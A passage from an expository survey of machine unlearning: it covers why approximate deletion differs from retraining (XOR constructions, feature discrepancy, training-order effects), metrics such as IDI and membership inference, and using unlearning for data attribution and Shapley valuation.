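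- The shortcut is the label multiplied by a constant, c. It works for every example.
- The XOR feature is the product of two numbers, z₁ and z₂, whose signs are random. Neither number is any use by itself. In the retain set, the sign of the product matches the label, and in the forget set it is the opposite of the label.

The forget set is a fraction ε of the data, and its numbers are larger so that the two groups cancel exactly. If ε is 0.1, the label times the product is 0.1 for every retained example and −0.9 for every example in the forget set. The average over all the data is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so training never moves the network towards the product, and the network learns only the shortcut. Deleting the forget set raises the average to 0.1, and the product becomes useful. The two groups can be made to cancel in this way however small ε is.

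The network in the proof is

f = as + ½(u₁z₁ + u₂z₂)² − ½(v₁z₁ + v₂z₂)²,

where s is the shortcut. The squares allow it to represent a product, since (z₁ + z₂)² − (z₁ − z₂)² = 4z₁z₂. The weights u and v start out equal, so the squared terms cancel, and training on all the data leaves them that way. In retraining, both clues get stronger but at different rates. The shortcut weight a gains a fixed amount for each unit of progress, while the weights behind the XOR feature grow in proportion to their current size, like compound interest. If G measures the progress and δ is the starting size of u and v, the shortcut weight is cG/ε and the coefficient of the product is δ² sinh(2G), which grows roughly like e^(2G). The XOR feature therefore dominates in the end.

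That end can take very long to reach, because progress slows as the fit improves. With ε = 0.1, δ = 1 and a weak shortcut (c = 0.3), the paper's formulas imply that the XOR feature overtakes the shortcut after about 7 units of training time (steps multiplied by step size). With c = 1, it takes about two trillion units. The theorem proves that a tiny deletion can require a new feature, but not that this happens in training runs of ordinary length.

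Random labelling cannot make this switch. It trains the original model on the forget set with labels chosen at random, so the loss is lowest when the output is zero, meaning even odds. Training stops changing the model once the shortcut and the XOR feature cancel on the forget set, even if the shortcut remains. On the retained examples, where the product is nine times smaller at ε = 0.1, the shortcut still supplies nine times as much of the output as the XOR feature does. Fine-tuning on the retain set at the same time leads to the same balance.

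Gradient ascent on the forget set weakens the shortcut and strengthens the XOR feature, so it passes through the balance that retraining reaches. But the original model is very confident about the forget set, so the gradients are tiny at first. When the shortcut is strong or the starting weights are small, gradient ascent takes almost as long as retraining. It also has to stop at the right moment, because the shortcut weight keeps falling past zero. Plain fine-tuning on the retain set would eventually reach that balance too, but by the same formulas it takes longer than retraining, because the shortcut already fits the retained examples and leaves little error to learn from.

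### Missing features in a real network

Dolgova and colleagues looked for similar changes in ViT-Tiny, a small image classifier. They started from weights pretrained on a large, general image collection, fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, and then deleted one class from each of the dataset's 20 groups of classes, or 20% of the data. Features can vary between training runs, so they compared sets of 20 models with different random seeds.

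Their feature-discrepancy measure uses the network's activity just before the last layer on a shared set of pictures. They split this activity into principal components, the directions along which it varies most, and group components from different retrained models that respond to the pictures in similar ways. Each group counts as one feature. Feature t has an average strength w_t, and ρ_t is its correlation with the best match in the unlearned models. The discrepancy is

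D = √(Σ w_t² d_t²) / √(Σ w_t²), where d_t = √(1 − min(1, ρ_t/γ)²).

A correlation of γ or more counts as a full match. D is 0 if the unlearned models have every feature of the retrained ones, and 1 if they have none of them. Suppose there are two features, with strengths 3 and 4. If the unlearned models fully match the weaker feature but have a correlation of only 0.6γ with the stronger one, the values of d are 0 and 0.8, and D is 3.2/5 = 0.64. Swapping the two sets of models gives a measure of the features that unlearning left behind or created but retraining would not have produced.

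The discrepancies between the original and retrained models were similar in size in both directions, so the retrained models had lost some features and gained others. None of the eight unlearning methods came close to the retrained features on the forget set. Some stayed near the original model, while others moved far from it without getting closer to the retrained one.

To see whether this mattered later, Dolgova and colleagues froze each network and trained a new last layer to recognise 102 kinds of flower. The middle column gives the discrepancy on the flower pictures:

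| Model | Accuracy on deleted classes | Feature discrepancy | Accuracy on flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0% | 0 | 90.3% |
| Original | about 100% | 0.049 | 89.7% |
| Influence unlearning | 100% | 0.050 | 89.7% |
| Representation unlearning | 2.8% | 0.079 | 85.6% |
| LTD | 0% | 0.099 | 85.5% |
| SalUn | 0.9% | 0.134 | 80.4% |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 0.3% | 0.139 | 79.6% |
| NegGrad+ (ascent on the forget set, descent on the retain set) | 0% | 0.144 | 84.4% |
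| AMUN (adversarial unlearning) | 2.1% | 0.151 | 78.0% |
| Random labels | 0.4% | 0.160 | 75.5% |

Models that lacked more of the retrained model's features generally did worse on flowers. But influence unlearning, which had deleted almost nothing, gave the best result. The original model already had nearly all the features that mattered for flowers, so most of the loss must come from features that the other methods destroyed rather than from new ones they failed to learn. This problem differs from the one in the XOR construction, though both leave the model without something that retraining would give it.

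The damage also lowers ordinary test accuracy, which would distort a measurement of what the deleted classes contributed. Accuracy over all hundred classes was about 87% for the original model and 70.8% for the retrained one, so the deleted classes contributed about 16 points. Random labelling lowered accuracy to 65.1%, which would put their contribution at about 22 points.

Two models that give the same outputs now can give different outputs after further training if their features differ. Suppose one model has a feature with value 2 and a last-layer weight of 1, and another has a feature with value 1 and a weight of 2. Both output 2. A gradient step changes each weight in proportion to its feature, so a step that lowers the second model's weight by 0.1 lowers the first's by 0.2. The first model now outputs 1.6 and the second 1.9. Dolgova and colleagues prove more generally that if two models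 give the same outputs but their features differ in direction or strength, some single training step on the last layer will make their outputs differ.

They tested this by partial relearning, training a new last layer on the retain set plus half of the forget set and then measuring accuracy on the whole forget set. The methods with larger feature mismatches ended up further from the retrained model, except for influence unlearning, which behaved like the original model. Representation unlearning matched retraining best on the usual accuracies, but had the largest feature mismatch on the forget set and one of the largest gaps after relearning.

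To check that the mismatch caused these gaps, they added the missing features to the unlearned networks by copying their responses from retrained models. For SalUn, this recovered most of the lost accuracy on flowers and on a collection of cat and dog breeds, whereas adding random responses did not. In the relearning test, they also removed features that the retrained models lacked, and SalUn's gap shrank substantially. Removing the same features but adding random ones shrank SalUn's gap less and widened AMUN's. A network should behave more like the retrained one after receiving some of its features, but the random controls show that it matters which features are missing. The procedure needs a retrained model, so it can diagnose a bad deletion but can't replace retraining.

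The same broad pattern appeared in ResNet-56, a different network, even when the forget set was only 4.64% of the data (sea creatures in pictures with blue borders, and plants in pictures with green ones). On a dataset of house numbers, most methods left the model close to the original. Dolgova and colleagues do not claim that every deletion changes what retraining would learn. A person who wants a photograph removed may not care whether the model gains the feature it would have learned without that photograph. The difference between deletion and retraining matters more to a developer who will train the model further, or to someone who wants to know what the photographs contributed.

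### The order of training

Large language models are usually trained in stages, for example first on general text, then on following instructions, then on refusing dangerous requests. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) ask whether one "local" deletion method, which uses only gradients computed on the forget set, can work for two models that went through the same stages in different orders. The goal is retrain equivalence, which requires the unlearned model's predictions on test data to stay within a chosen distance of the retrained model's.

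Their theorem concerns linear regression with so many weights that the data leave some directions undetermined. One model trains on dataset A and then on B, and the other on B and then on A. The ridge penalty in each stage pulls the weights towards where the previous stage left them, so the two models finish with different weights. Let Δ₀ be this difference. Both models then take t steps of gradient ascent on the same forget set. Each step depends on the model's own predictions and on the labels, but the labels are the same for both models and cancel when we subtract one update from the other. This leaves

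Δ_t = (I + M)ᵗ Δ₀, where M = (2η/k) XᵀX.

Here X holds the features of the k deleted examples and η is the step size. Multiplying by I + M stretches the difference in every direction that the deleted examples cover and leaves it alone in the others. After enough steps, the average squared distance between the two models' test predictions is at least a positive constant times

(1 + ρ)^(2t),

where ρ is an average of the stretch per step. With ρ = 0.1 and t = 50, this factor is about 13,800, so the distance itself grows about 117-fold. The two models cannot then both be close to one retrained model. Giving each model its own retrained counterpart, trained in the matching order, would not help. The distance between the counterparts is fixed, while the unlearned models keep moving apart.

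However, gradient ascent on a squared loss ruins every model if it runs long enough, whatever the order of training. If each step raises a model's error on a deleted example by 10%, two models with errors of 0.10 and 0.11 will have errors of 11.7 and 12.9 after 50 steps. The models have moved apart, but both are useless. A sensible developer would stop much earlier, and under the theorem both models can still be within the chosen distance at that point.

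Yu and colleagues therefore tested short training runs on five Llama and Qwen language models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model in four stages, which covered following instructions, facts about the invented authors in TOFU, school mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests. The first three stages always came in that order, but the refusal stage came first, second, third or last. They then used unlearning to remove the refusal training. Retraining without the refusal stage would follow the same sequence in all four cases, so the four unlearned versions of each language model share a single retrained model as their target. However, the experiments compare the unlearned versions only with one another and not with that retrained model.

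The table shows how far one pass of gradient ascent lowered the average log probability of refusing across the original wording and 20 paraphrases. The two largest models used a smaller step size, so only numbers in the same column are comparable.

| When the model learned to refuse | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Llama 13B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.9 | 14.9 | 0.5 | 5.3 | 0.1 |
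| Second | 5.3 | 7.2 | 0.3 | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| Third | 6.3 | 8.2 | 0.6 | 8.1 | 2.7 |
| Last | 0.2 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.9 |

Refusals were hardest to delete when the model had only just learned them, which Yu and colleagues call the recency effect. In the largest Qwen model, trying to delete them made refusing slightly more likely. The researchers repeated the experiment with NPO and SimNPO, two gentler variants of gradient ascent. The model that learned refusals last scored lowest on deletion in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. (The paper's text mentions one exception, but its results contain two, both for SimNPO on Qwen models.) Learning refusals last often preserved other abilities better, but not always. On the two largest models, the deletion's effect on mathematics accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points between training orders.

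Random variation doesn't seem to explain the early differences. With four random seeds on the smaller Qwen model, the results for each order were close together in the first few steps and spread out later. The starting point doesn't explain everything either, since some Llama models with almost identical predictions before the deletion diverged during it.

The order of training also affected which related answers disappeared. Yu and colleagues taught a small Llama model three responses to each of 40 unsafe prompts: a refusal and two differently worded agreements to help. They tried all six orders, then deleted one of the agreements by gradient ascent. When the model had learned the deleted agreement first, the other agreement became unlikely too. In the remaining four orders, only the deleted one did. This narrower result is closer to retraining, because a model retrained without one agreement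 would still have learned the other, though Yu and colleagues regard it as superficial. The broader result suits a developer who wants to remove the behaviour, a goal that Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish from untraining.

Yu and colleagues limit their conclusion to local methods. They exclude methods that use retained data, methods that prepare for deletion during training (as SISA does), and certified methods with more access to the model or data. They say that, for a model trained in stages, no single method can use only forget-set gradients, work without knowing the training history, and match retraining all at once. A developer with the retain set can at least check what the model should still predict.

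Using retained data does not always make a deletion match retraining. In the XOR construction, the model kept the shortcut after random labelling, even with fine-tuning on the retain set. The Newton step uses the retain set's Hessian and so is not local, but its usual derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss on all the data. A model trained in stages may be at a minimum only for the last stage. Yu and colleagues note that the amount of retained data a method needs tends to grow with the variety of that data. They also suggest testing for the effects people want from a deletion, rather than treating retraining as the only standard.

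### Information that survives inside the model

Lee and colleagues found that most unlearning methods mainly change a classifier's last layer. Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, show how easily such a change passes the usual tests. They took a network trained on CIFAR-10 and froze every layer except the last, so the earlier layers kept everything they had learned about the class to be deleted. They then trained the last layer to copy the original outputs with that class ruled out, which took 6.2 seconds. The result came closer to retraining on a membership inference test than any of the five published methods they compared, and came second on a direct comparison of outputs.

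Dolgova and colleagues gave every model a new last layer trained only on the retain set. Accuracy on the deleted classes fell to zero for all of the models, including the influence-unlearning model that had previously recognised those classes perfectly. The new layer was trained without any examples of the deleted classes, so it did not learn to predict them.

*An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal et al., 2026) explains why changing the last layer is enough to make a classifier appear to forget a class. Late in training, the classifier's features for each class gather around a class average, and the last-layer weights for that class point towards the same average. An unlearning method can turn one class's weights away from that average without moving the features. Gao and colleagues found roughly this pattern after applying several unlearning methods. The weights still lined up with the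 features for the retained classes, but not for the deleted one.

To measure what remains inside a network, Jeon and colleagues use the information difference index (IDI). For each layer, they estimate the mutual information I between its activity and a yes-or-no label for whether the picture belongs to the forget set. They do this by training a second network to tell the two kinds of picture apart from that activity. The index is

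IDI = Σ (I_unlearned − I_retrained) / Σ (I_original − I_retrained),

summed over the layers. A score of 0 means that the total matches the retrained model's, and 1 that it matches the original's. A negative score means that the unlearned model has lost more than retraining would remove. Suppose there are two layers, with information of 0.8 and 0.7 in the original model, 0.6 and 0.3 in the retrained one, and 0.7 and 0.6 in the unlearned one. The IDI is (0.1 + 0.3)/(0.2 + 0.4), or about 0.67. Positive and negative differences in separate layers can cancel, so a score of 0 does not prove that the layers match one by one.

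These are some of the results after deleting one CIFAR-10 class. All the models got nearly every picture of that class wrong.

| Model | Success of a membership attack on the forget set | IDI |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 10.6% | 0 |
| SCRUB | 19.7% | −0.06 |
| Gradient ascent | 25.4% | 0.33 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 0.2% | 0.67 |
| Random labels | 0.0% | 0.83 |
| SalUn | 0.0% | 0.94 |

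SCRUB trains the model to match the original model on the retain set and diverge from it on the forget set. Its good result did not hold on ImageNet, where its IDI was 0.52 and SalUn's was 0.34. The index is therefore more useful for checking a particular deletion than for choosing one method for every case.

Jeon and colleagues also tried to recover the deleted class. They replaced each model's last layer with a random one and trained only that layer on 2% of the original data. The retrained model then reached at most 41% accuracy on the class, while the models produced by SalUn and random labelling reached more than 82%. Such easy recovery is a practical problem if the developer publishes the weights.

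Some recovery is normal even after retraining, as the results for ESC showed. Gao and colleagues trained a new linear layer on each network's features and found that the retrained CIFAR-10 model recovered 77% accuracy on the deleted class. SalUn's 93% is suspicious by comparison, but SCRUB's 75% is not. On CIFAR-100, the retrained model recovered 85%, more than SalUn's 78% and even more than the original model's 75%. A high recovery rate alone therefore doesn't show that deletion failed. The rate also depends on the test, as the 41% and 77% for retrained CIFAR-10 models show. (The feature injection test for linear models is easier to interpret because retraining always gives zero.)

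In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) retrained ten models to account for differences between random seeds. They compared networks by which pictures each one represents similarly, scoring the match from 0 to 1. On pictures of a deleted CIFAR-10 class, another retrained model had an average similarity of 0.80 to the ten. The original model scored 0.58. Models unlearned with selective synaptic dampening and SCRUB scored 0.60 and 0.52, although both methods had reduced accuracy on the class to zero. Many of the gaps they found were larger than the differences between retrained models.

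Comparing an unlearned model with retrained models is less informative when the retrained models have little in common. Dolgova and colleagues found this with ResNet-56, where one unlearning method produced a model at least as similar to a chosen retrained model as another retrained model was. Yong and colleagues stress that a result within the normal range for retrained models does not certify a deletion.

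The number of training steps needed to relearn the forget set has the same limitation as recovery rates. Yong and colleagues fine-tune unlearned models on a small part of the forget set and count the passes needed to reach 90% accuracy on the deleted class. They report that the leftover differences can make this recovery faster. But a retrained model may also learn to recognize trucks quickly because it was already trained on cars, so the useful figure is how much faster the unlearned model learns than the retrained one.

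### Why membership-inference scores can mislead

A low success rate for membership inference attacks doesn't prove deletion, though developers often treat it as proof. In the table of CIFAR-10 results, the attack wrongly identifies 10.6% of the forget set as training data in the retrained model, which never saw any of it. SalUn's rate is 0%, so it differs from the retrained model on this measure. Matching the retrained rate doesn't prove deletion either. On ImageNet, CF-5 had an attack rate of 10.2%, close to the retrained model's 9.4%, but its IDI was 0.70.

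Average accuracy can hide the risk to the most vulnerable people. If an attack can only guess for 990 deleted examples but always identifies 10 that the model had memorised, its overall accuracy is 50.5%, which looks harmless. In *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) attack vulnerable examples individually instead of testing a random sample. Against a deletion method based on gradient ascent, they identified at least 20% of the targeted deleted pictures in two image datasets while wrongly flagging 1% of unseen pictures as deleted ones. Blind guessing with the same rate of false positives would identify only 1% of the deleted pictures. At that rate, they also identified up to 54% of targeted sequences of seven words or word pieces in a language model.

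They also separate two questions that a single attack score tends to combine. One attack is meant to distinguish a deleted example from one that was never in the data, which measures privacy risk. The other is meant to distinguish the unlearned model's output on an example from a retrained model's, which measures how closely the deletion imitates retraining. They found that most approximate methods did not imitate retraining closely.

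A yes-or-no attack is also poorly suited to measuring approximate deletion, which may remove only part of an example's influence. In *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out that some attacks mistake an easy picture for a training example because the model is confident about it. More accurate attacks train new models for each example they test, which can take more computation than retraining. Wang and colleagues instead place the unlearned model's response on a scale between that of the original model and that of a model that never saw the example. A score near 1 means the model still fits the example as the original did, and a score near 0 means it is relying on what it learned from other data. They found that current methods risk both removing too little of the deleted examples' influence and damaging what the model learned from retained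 examples.

A test on the forget set alone can miss harm to the privacy of people whose data was kept. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes an attack that compares a model's predictions before and after a deletion to sort examples into deleted, retained and never seen. In experiments with five unlearning methods and six datasets, deletion could make the retained examples easier to identify. The attacker needs access to both versions of the model. This is realistic when a company updates a public service and someone has saved the earlier predictions.

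How much leftover information matters depends on who can access it and on the purpose of the deletion. Outsiders who can see only a model's answers can attempt membership inference but cannot replace its last layer, whereas those who can download the weights can do both. A developer trying to remove a dangerous ability may want to leave less of it recoverable than retraining would.

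## Measuring a subset's contribution by unlearning it

To measure what a subset S contributed, a researcher scores the trained model on a test, unlearns S, and scores the model again. The drop in the score is the estimated contribution of S. Approximate unlearning adds errors to this estimate, but even with perfect deletion, the researcher has to decide which models to compare.

### Leave-one-out and Shapley contributions

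Write v(T) for the score of a model trained on the sources in T. A source's leave-one-out contribution is the score with all the sources minus the score with all but that one. Suppose there are three sources, A, B and C, and B is a copy of A:

| Sources in the training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| A, B or both | 0.7 |
| C | 0.6 |
| C with A, B or both | 0.8 |

Removing A or B alone leaves accuracy unchanged because the other remains. Removing C lowers accuracy from 0.8 to 0.7. The leave-one-out contributions of A, B and C are therefore 0, 0 and 0.1. They add up to 0.1, although the three sources together raised accuracy by 0.3.

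*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) also uses the change after retraining as its ground truth. It points out that choosing an influential set by ranking items individually ignores how they interact. In the example, the two sources with the highest leave-one-out contributions are C and either duplicate. Removing that pair lowers accuracy to 0.7, but removing A and B lowers it to 0.6.

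The Shapley value handles duplicates by averaging over every order in which the sources could have arrived. If P is the set of sources that come before source i in a given order, then

φ_i = the average over all orders of v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P).

A adds 0.2 if it arrives before B and nothing if it arrives after. It arrives before B in three of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 0.1. B's value is also 0.1, for the same reason. C adds 0.1 in every order, so its value is 0.1 too. The three values add up to the full 0.3.

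As with duplicate input features, the leave-one-out contribution suits a developer deciding whether to keep paying for A. Shapley values suit someone dividing revenue among the sources, because they distribute the whole gain and treat interchangeable sources equally.

But the values depend on what counts as one source. If A's owner splits the data between two companies, and either half is enough to reach 0.7, three interchangeable sources share the 0.2 and get 0.067 each. A's owner then collects 0.133 instead of 0.1, at B's expense. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* calls this a shell company attack and proposes a version of the Shapley value that resists it. *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* (Shen, Yang and Liu, 2026) argues that the structure of the validation set also distorts the values, which people often assume depend only on the training data and the model.

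Leave-one-out contributions for n sources require n + 1 trained models. Exact Shapley values require one for each of the 2ⁿ possible subsets, which is 8 models for three sources and 1,024 for ten. *Local Shapley* (2026) reduces the work by considering only the training points relevant to a given test prediction. Unlearning instead makes each model quicker to obtain.

### Unlearning one dataset at a time

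Isonuma and Titov call their method UnTrac. It estimates a whole dataset's leave-one-out contribution by running gradient ascent on that dataset and adding up the change in loss over the batches of a test set:

contribution of Z = Σ [L(z′, θ_T) − L(z′, θ_0)], summed over the test batches z′.

Here θ_0 are the trained parameters and θ_T are the parameters after T steps of ascent on dataset Z. A positive score means Z had helped the model predict the test set. If the test set consists of toxic text, a dataset with a high score made the model more likely to write such text.

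A small ascent step of size η on a training batch z changes the loss on z′ by about

η ∇L(z) · ∇L(z′),

so the loss rises most when the two gradients point the same way. Several older measures amount to taking this step once. A plain gradient step gives GradDot, a normalised one gives GradCos, and a Newton step gives the influence function. TracIn uses the same product of gradients but adds it up over copies of the model saved during training. UnTrac takes many steps and recomputes the gradient at each one.

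The product of the two gradients is the same in either order, so UnTrac-Inv unlearns the test set instead and measures how much the loss rises on each training dataset. This takes one unlearning run per test set, however many training datasets there are, whereas UnTrac needs one run per training dataset. The swap is a good approximation only for a few steps with large batches, because after that the two procedures lead to different model parameters.

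Isonuma and Titov first tested whether unlearning overstates the contribution of training data that merely shares the test's answer format. For example, gradient ascent on arithmetic questions with numerical answers might make a model stop answering in numerals at all, and so damage its performance on an unrelated task that also has numerical answers. They fine-tuned a T5 model with 3 billion parameters on four small datasets, two with a task similar to the test and two with an unrelated one. Within each pair, only one dataset had the test's answer format. Retraining showed that the similar tasks mattered and that the format hardly did. UnTrac and UnTrac-Inv both ranked the two similar tasks above the unrelated ones, unlike most of the older measures. But UnTrac gave the unrelated task a higher score when the format matched, which retraining did not, so it still overstated the effect of format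 to some extent.

The second experiment used a language model with 125 million parameters, pretrained on eight datasets that included books, news, Wikipedia and web pages. The ground truth came from retraining the model eight times, leaving out one dataset each time. The test sets contained toxic statements about minorities (ToxiGen), sentences linking occupations to genders (WinoBias) and false answers to questions (TruthfulQA). The table shows the correlation between each method's estimates and the ground truth, first with training datasets of equal size and then with unequal ones. "Arnoldi" and "LISSA" are two ways of approximating the inverse Hessian.

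| Method | ToxiGen, equal | WinoBias, equal | TruthfulQA, equal | ToxiGen, unequal | WinoBias, unequal | TruthfulQA, unequal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDot | −0.12 | 0.42 | 0.16 | −0.25 | 0.45 | −0.52 |
| GradCos | −0.05 | 0.52 | 0.45 | −0.34 | 0.50 | −0.40 |
| Influence (Arnoldi) | −0.07 | 0.56 | 0.25 | −0.34 | 0.58 | −0.36 |
| Influence (LISSA) | −0.04 | 0.39 | −0.18 | 0.07 | −0.09 | −0.10 |
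| TracIn | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.59 | −0.19 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| UnTrac | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| UnTrac-Inv | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.36 |

Only UnTrac and UnTrac-Inv had positive correlations in all six columns. Many of these correlations are modest, since a correlation of 0.4 leaves 84% of the variation unexplained. Eight datasets are too few for a reliable correlation, which is why Isonuma and Titov split each test set into parts and averaged the results. They chose the unlearning settings based on results on ToxiGen, so the correlations in the ToxiGen columns are probably slightly inflated.

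UnTrac's results depend heavily on its settings. With equal dataset sizes, its correlation on ToxiGen was 0.42 with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight, but −0.15 with plain gradient steps. A researcher who chose plain steps would have got roughly the wrong ranking and could not have known without retraining. One step of unlearning was also too few, which may explain why the older one-step measures did poorly. The effect of gradient ascent also depends on the order in which the model learned its training data, so the contribution scores do too.

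### Unlearning the output instead of the training data

An image generator may have learned from hundreds of thousands of pictures or more, and people usually want to know which of them led to a particular output. Unlearning each training picture in turn would take far too long. UnTrac-Inv instead unlearns the output and measures the effect on each training picture, which requires only one unlearning run per output.

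Ko, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis*, give the reason for expecting this to work. Let g_z and g_t be the loss gradients for a training example z and a test example t. The influence function's estimate of how removing z changes the loss on t is proportional to

g_tᵀ H⁻¹ g_z.

The Hessian is symmetric, so exchanging z and t gives the same number. Ko and colleagues tested whether this holds in real training by comparing two sets of models. They used one set to measure how removing a training example changed the loss on a test example, and the other to measure how adding the test example to the data changed the loss on the training example. In logistic regression on three image datasets, the two effects had a correlation of at least 0.96, but a rank correlation of only 0.73 to 0.90. For a small neural network, the effects of single examples were too small to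 distinguish from random variation in training, so they compared 30 groups of examples, in which the share of mislabelled examples rose evenly from 0% to 100%. The correlation was at least 0.85, but this test was fairly easy because the groups differed so much in quality.

The symmetry weakens for examples with high leverage. In a linear model, influence estimates are too small for high-leverage training points. The reversed method does not correct this, because unlearning the test example rescales every score by the same factor, which depends on the test example's leverage. Unusual training examples often have high leverage, so they will tend to get too little credit.

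Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024), in *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, applied the reversal to an image generator. They treat the generated picture as if it had been in the training data, and unlearn it with the update

θ ← θ + (α/N) F⁻¹ ∇L(generated picture),

where N is the number of training images, α sets the step size and F is the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. Dividing by F makes the steps small for weights that matter a lot to the training data, so the model keeps most of its other abilities. They change only some of the weights that connect the text prompt to the picture. A training image's score is the rise in its own loss.

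They tested this on a model trained on about 118,000 captioned photographs. For each of 110 generated pictures, they removed the highest-scoring training images, retrained from scratch, and measured how much worse the new model represented the generated picture. The table gives the rise in loss, in thousandths:

| How the removed images were chosen | 500 removed | 1,000 removed | 4,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
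| At random | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Visual similarity (DINO) | 4.8 | 5.6 | 8.1 |
| Influence estimates (D-TRAK) | 5.4 | 6.6 | 9.6 |
| Unlearning the generated picture | 5.6 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Unlearning without the Fisher matrix | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Unlearning clearly found images that mattered, but its lead over D-TRAK is within the margin of error, and D-TRAK did better when the measure was the pixel difference between the original picture and the one the retrained model generated. The last row, the most important for measurement, shows that without the Fisher matrix, gradient ascent damaged the model so broadly that the rise in an image's loss no longer indicated whether the image had contributed, and the selection was no better than chance.

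Unlearning takes one run, but the method must then compute the loss on every training image. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that an improved version takes two hours per picture with 100,000 training images. Image services typically charge 5 to 10 cents per picture, so running it each time would cost far more than the picture earns. The researchers therefore ran it on 5,000 generated pictures, scoring only the 10,000 most similar training images for each, and trained a network to predict the resulting rankings. A search with that network takes a few seconds. Because the network learned from unlearning scores rather than from retraining, it can also learn the errors in those scores.

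Later work found the 2024 method less reliable. *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* compared it with a new method, MUCS, on three image datasets. For each of 20 generated pictures, the researchers removed the 2% of training images that a method ranked highest, retrained the model, and generated the picture again from the same random seed. They calculated how often a picture changed more after this removal than after a random one. A rate of 50% means the method is no better than chance. The 2024 method scored between 51% and 55%, the best influence-based method between 72% and 79%, and MUCS between 76% and 90%. The researchers suggest that the 2024 method's settings are hard to choose.

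MUCS differs from the older method mainly in limiting the damage. It continues ordinary training on the real data while raising the loss on the generated picture, and it stops when that loss approaches the loss of an untrained network. Beyond that point, a higher loss would not mean the model had forgotten more. MUCS also divides each training image's change in loss by the image's loss, because a rise of 0.1 means more for an image that started at 0.1 than for one at 0.5.

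Choi, Koo and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning*, applied the approach to music generators, where such scores might help credit the original artists. *Integrated Influence* (2025) unlearns a test example for a different purpose. It constructs a baseline dataset that carries no information about the example, then measures the real data against that baseline.

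In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) make two altered copies of a language model. They update one with ten steps of gradient ascent on a generated text and the other with ten steps of gradient descent. A training passage's score is the absolute difference between its losses under the two copies. They trained small GPT-2-style models on Wikipedia abstracts and on books from Project Gutenberg. To check the scores on four texts generated by the books model, they removed the 20, 50 or 100 highest-scoring passages and retrained. The loss on the generated text rose more than when they removed passages chosen by keyword search, text similarity or an influence-based method.

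Most of their evidence comes from a quicker test, which trains the model for one step on the chosen passages and measures how much the probability of the generated text changes. The test shows that the passages are related to the text, but not what would have happened without them. For a single Wikipedia passage, plain keyword search did better on this test than unlearning. The test also takes the absolute value of the change, so a passage that made the text less likely can score as high as one that made it more likely, which is a problem for anyone paying contributors.

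### Unlearning Shapley

Unlearning Shapley, a method from 2025, estimates the Shapley values of data sources starting from one trained model. It scores a coalition, which is any group of training sources, by unlearning all the other sources from that model. The change in score when a source is added to a coalition is that source's marginal contribution. The method averages these contributions over a random sample of coalitions because there are too many to score them all.

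Its developers used 1,000 samples to value single examples, but only 10 to value 100 larger subsets. In the example with duplicates, estimating A's value of 0.1 from ten random orders would give a standard error of about 0.03, even if every deletion were exact.

The unlearning step is gradient ascent with two restraints. It minimises

−L(forget set) + ‖θ − θ̂‖² + KL(new predictions, original predictions).

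The first term raises the loss on the forget set, and the second keeps the parameters near their trained values, θ̂. The third uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, to keep predictions close to the original model's. The method applies this term to the test data, which is an odd choice for measurement. The contribution is the change in performance on the test data, and the penalty discourages that change, so it will tend to make the contributions too small.

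Full valuation gives every source a value. Partial valuation is for someone who has the trained model, a test set and one source, but not the rest of the training data. This would be useful to a publisher or a data broker. The developers checked it against an exact Shapley value with only two players, the target source and everything else:

½ [v(target) + v(all) − v(rest)].

Half of this value depends on how well a model trained on the target alone would do. Unlearning the target from the full model can estimate v(all) − v(rest), but it gives no direct information about v(target). That may explain why the estimates agreed less well with the Shapley value than with retraining:

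| Data | Rank correlation with the exact Shapley value | Rank correlation with the score after retraining without the source |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.28 | −0.65 |
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 0.16 | −0.19 |
| Three text collections | 0.14 | −0.54 |

The negative signs in the last column are expected, because removing a valuable source should make the model worse. But the evidence is weak. Each image dataset had only ten subsets, and a single rank correlation among ten items must reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level. The subsets were also random splits of the same data, so there was little difference in value for any method to detect.

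Another check compared the unlearned models directly with retrained ones. The rank correlation between their performance was 0.67 on CIFAR-10 and 0.81 on the text, but −0.10 on the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST. An unlearned model's performance on Fashion-MNIST therefore did not usefully predict the retrained model's.

Unlearning Shapley was also worse than retraining-based methods at finding mislabelled examples. Retraining without a mislabelled example can improve the model, which gives that example a negative contribution. Its developers suggest that unlearning such an example from an already trained model has much less effect.

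The savings grow with the size of the model. Unlearning took 1 second on Fashion-MNIST, where training took 20 seconds, and 23 seconds on CIFAR-10, where training took about 3 minutes. For a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and a million texts, unlearning took 5.4 minutes instead of 17.7 hours, which is 195 times faster.

### How unlearning error enters the score

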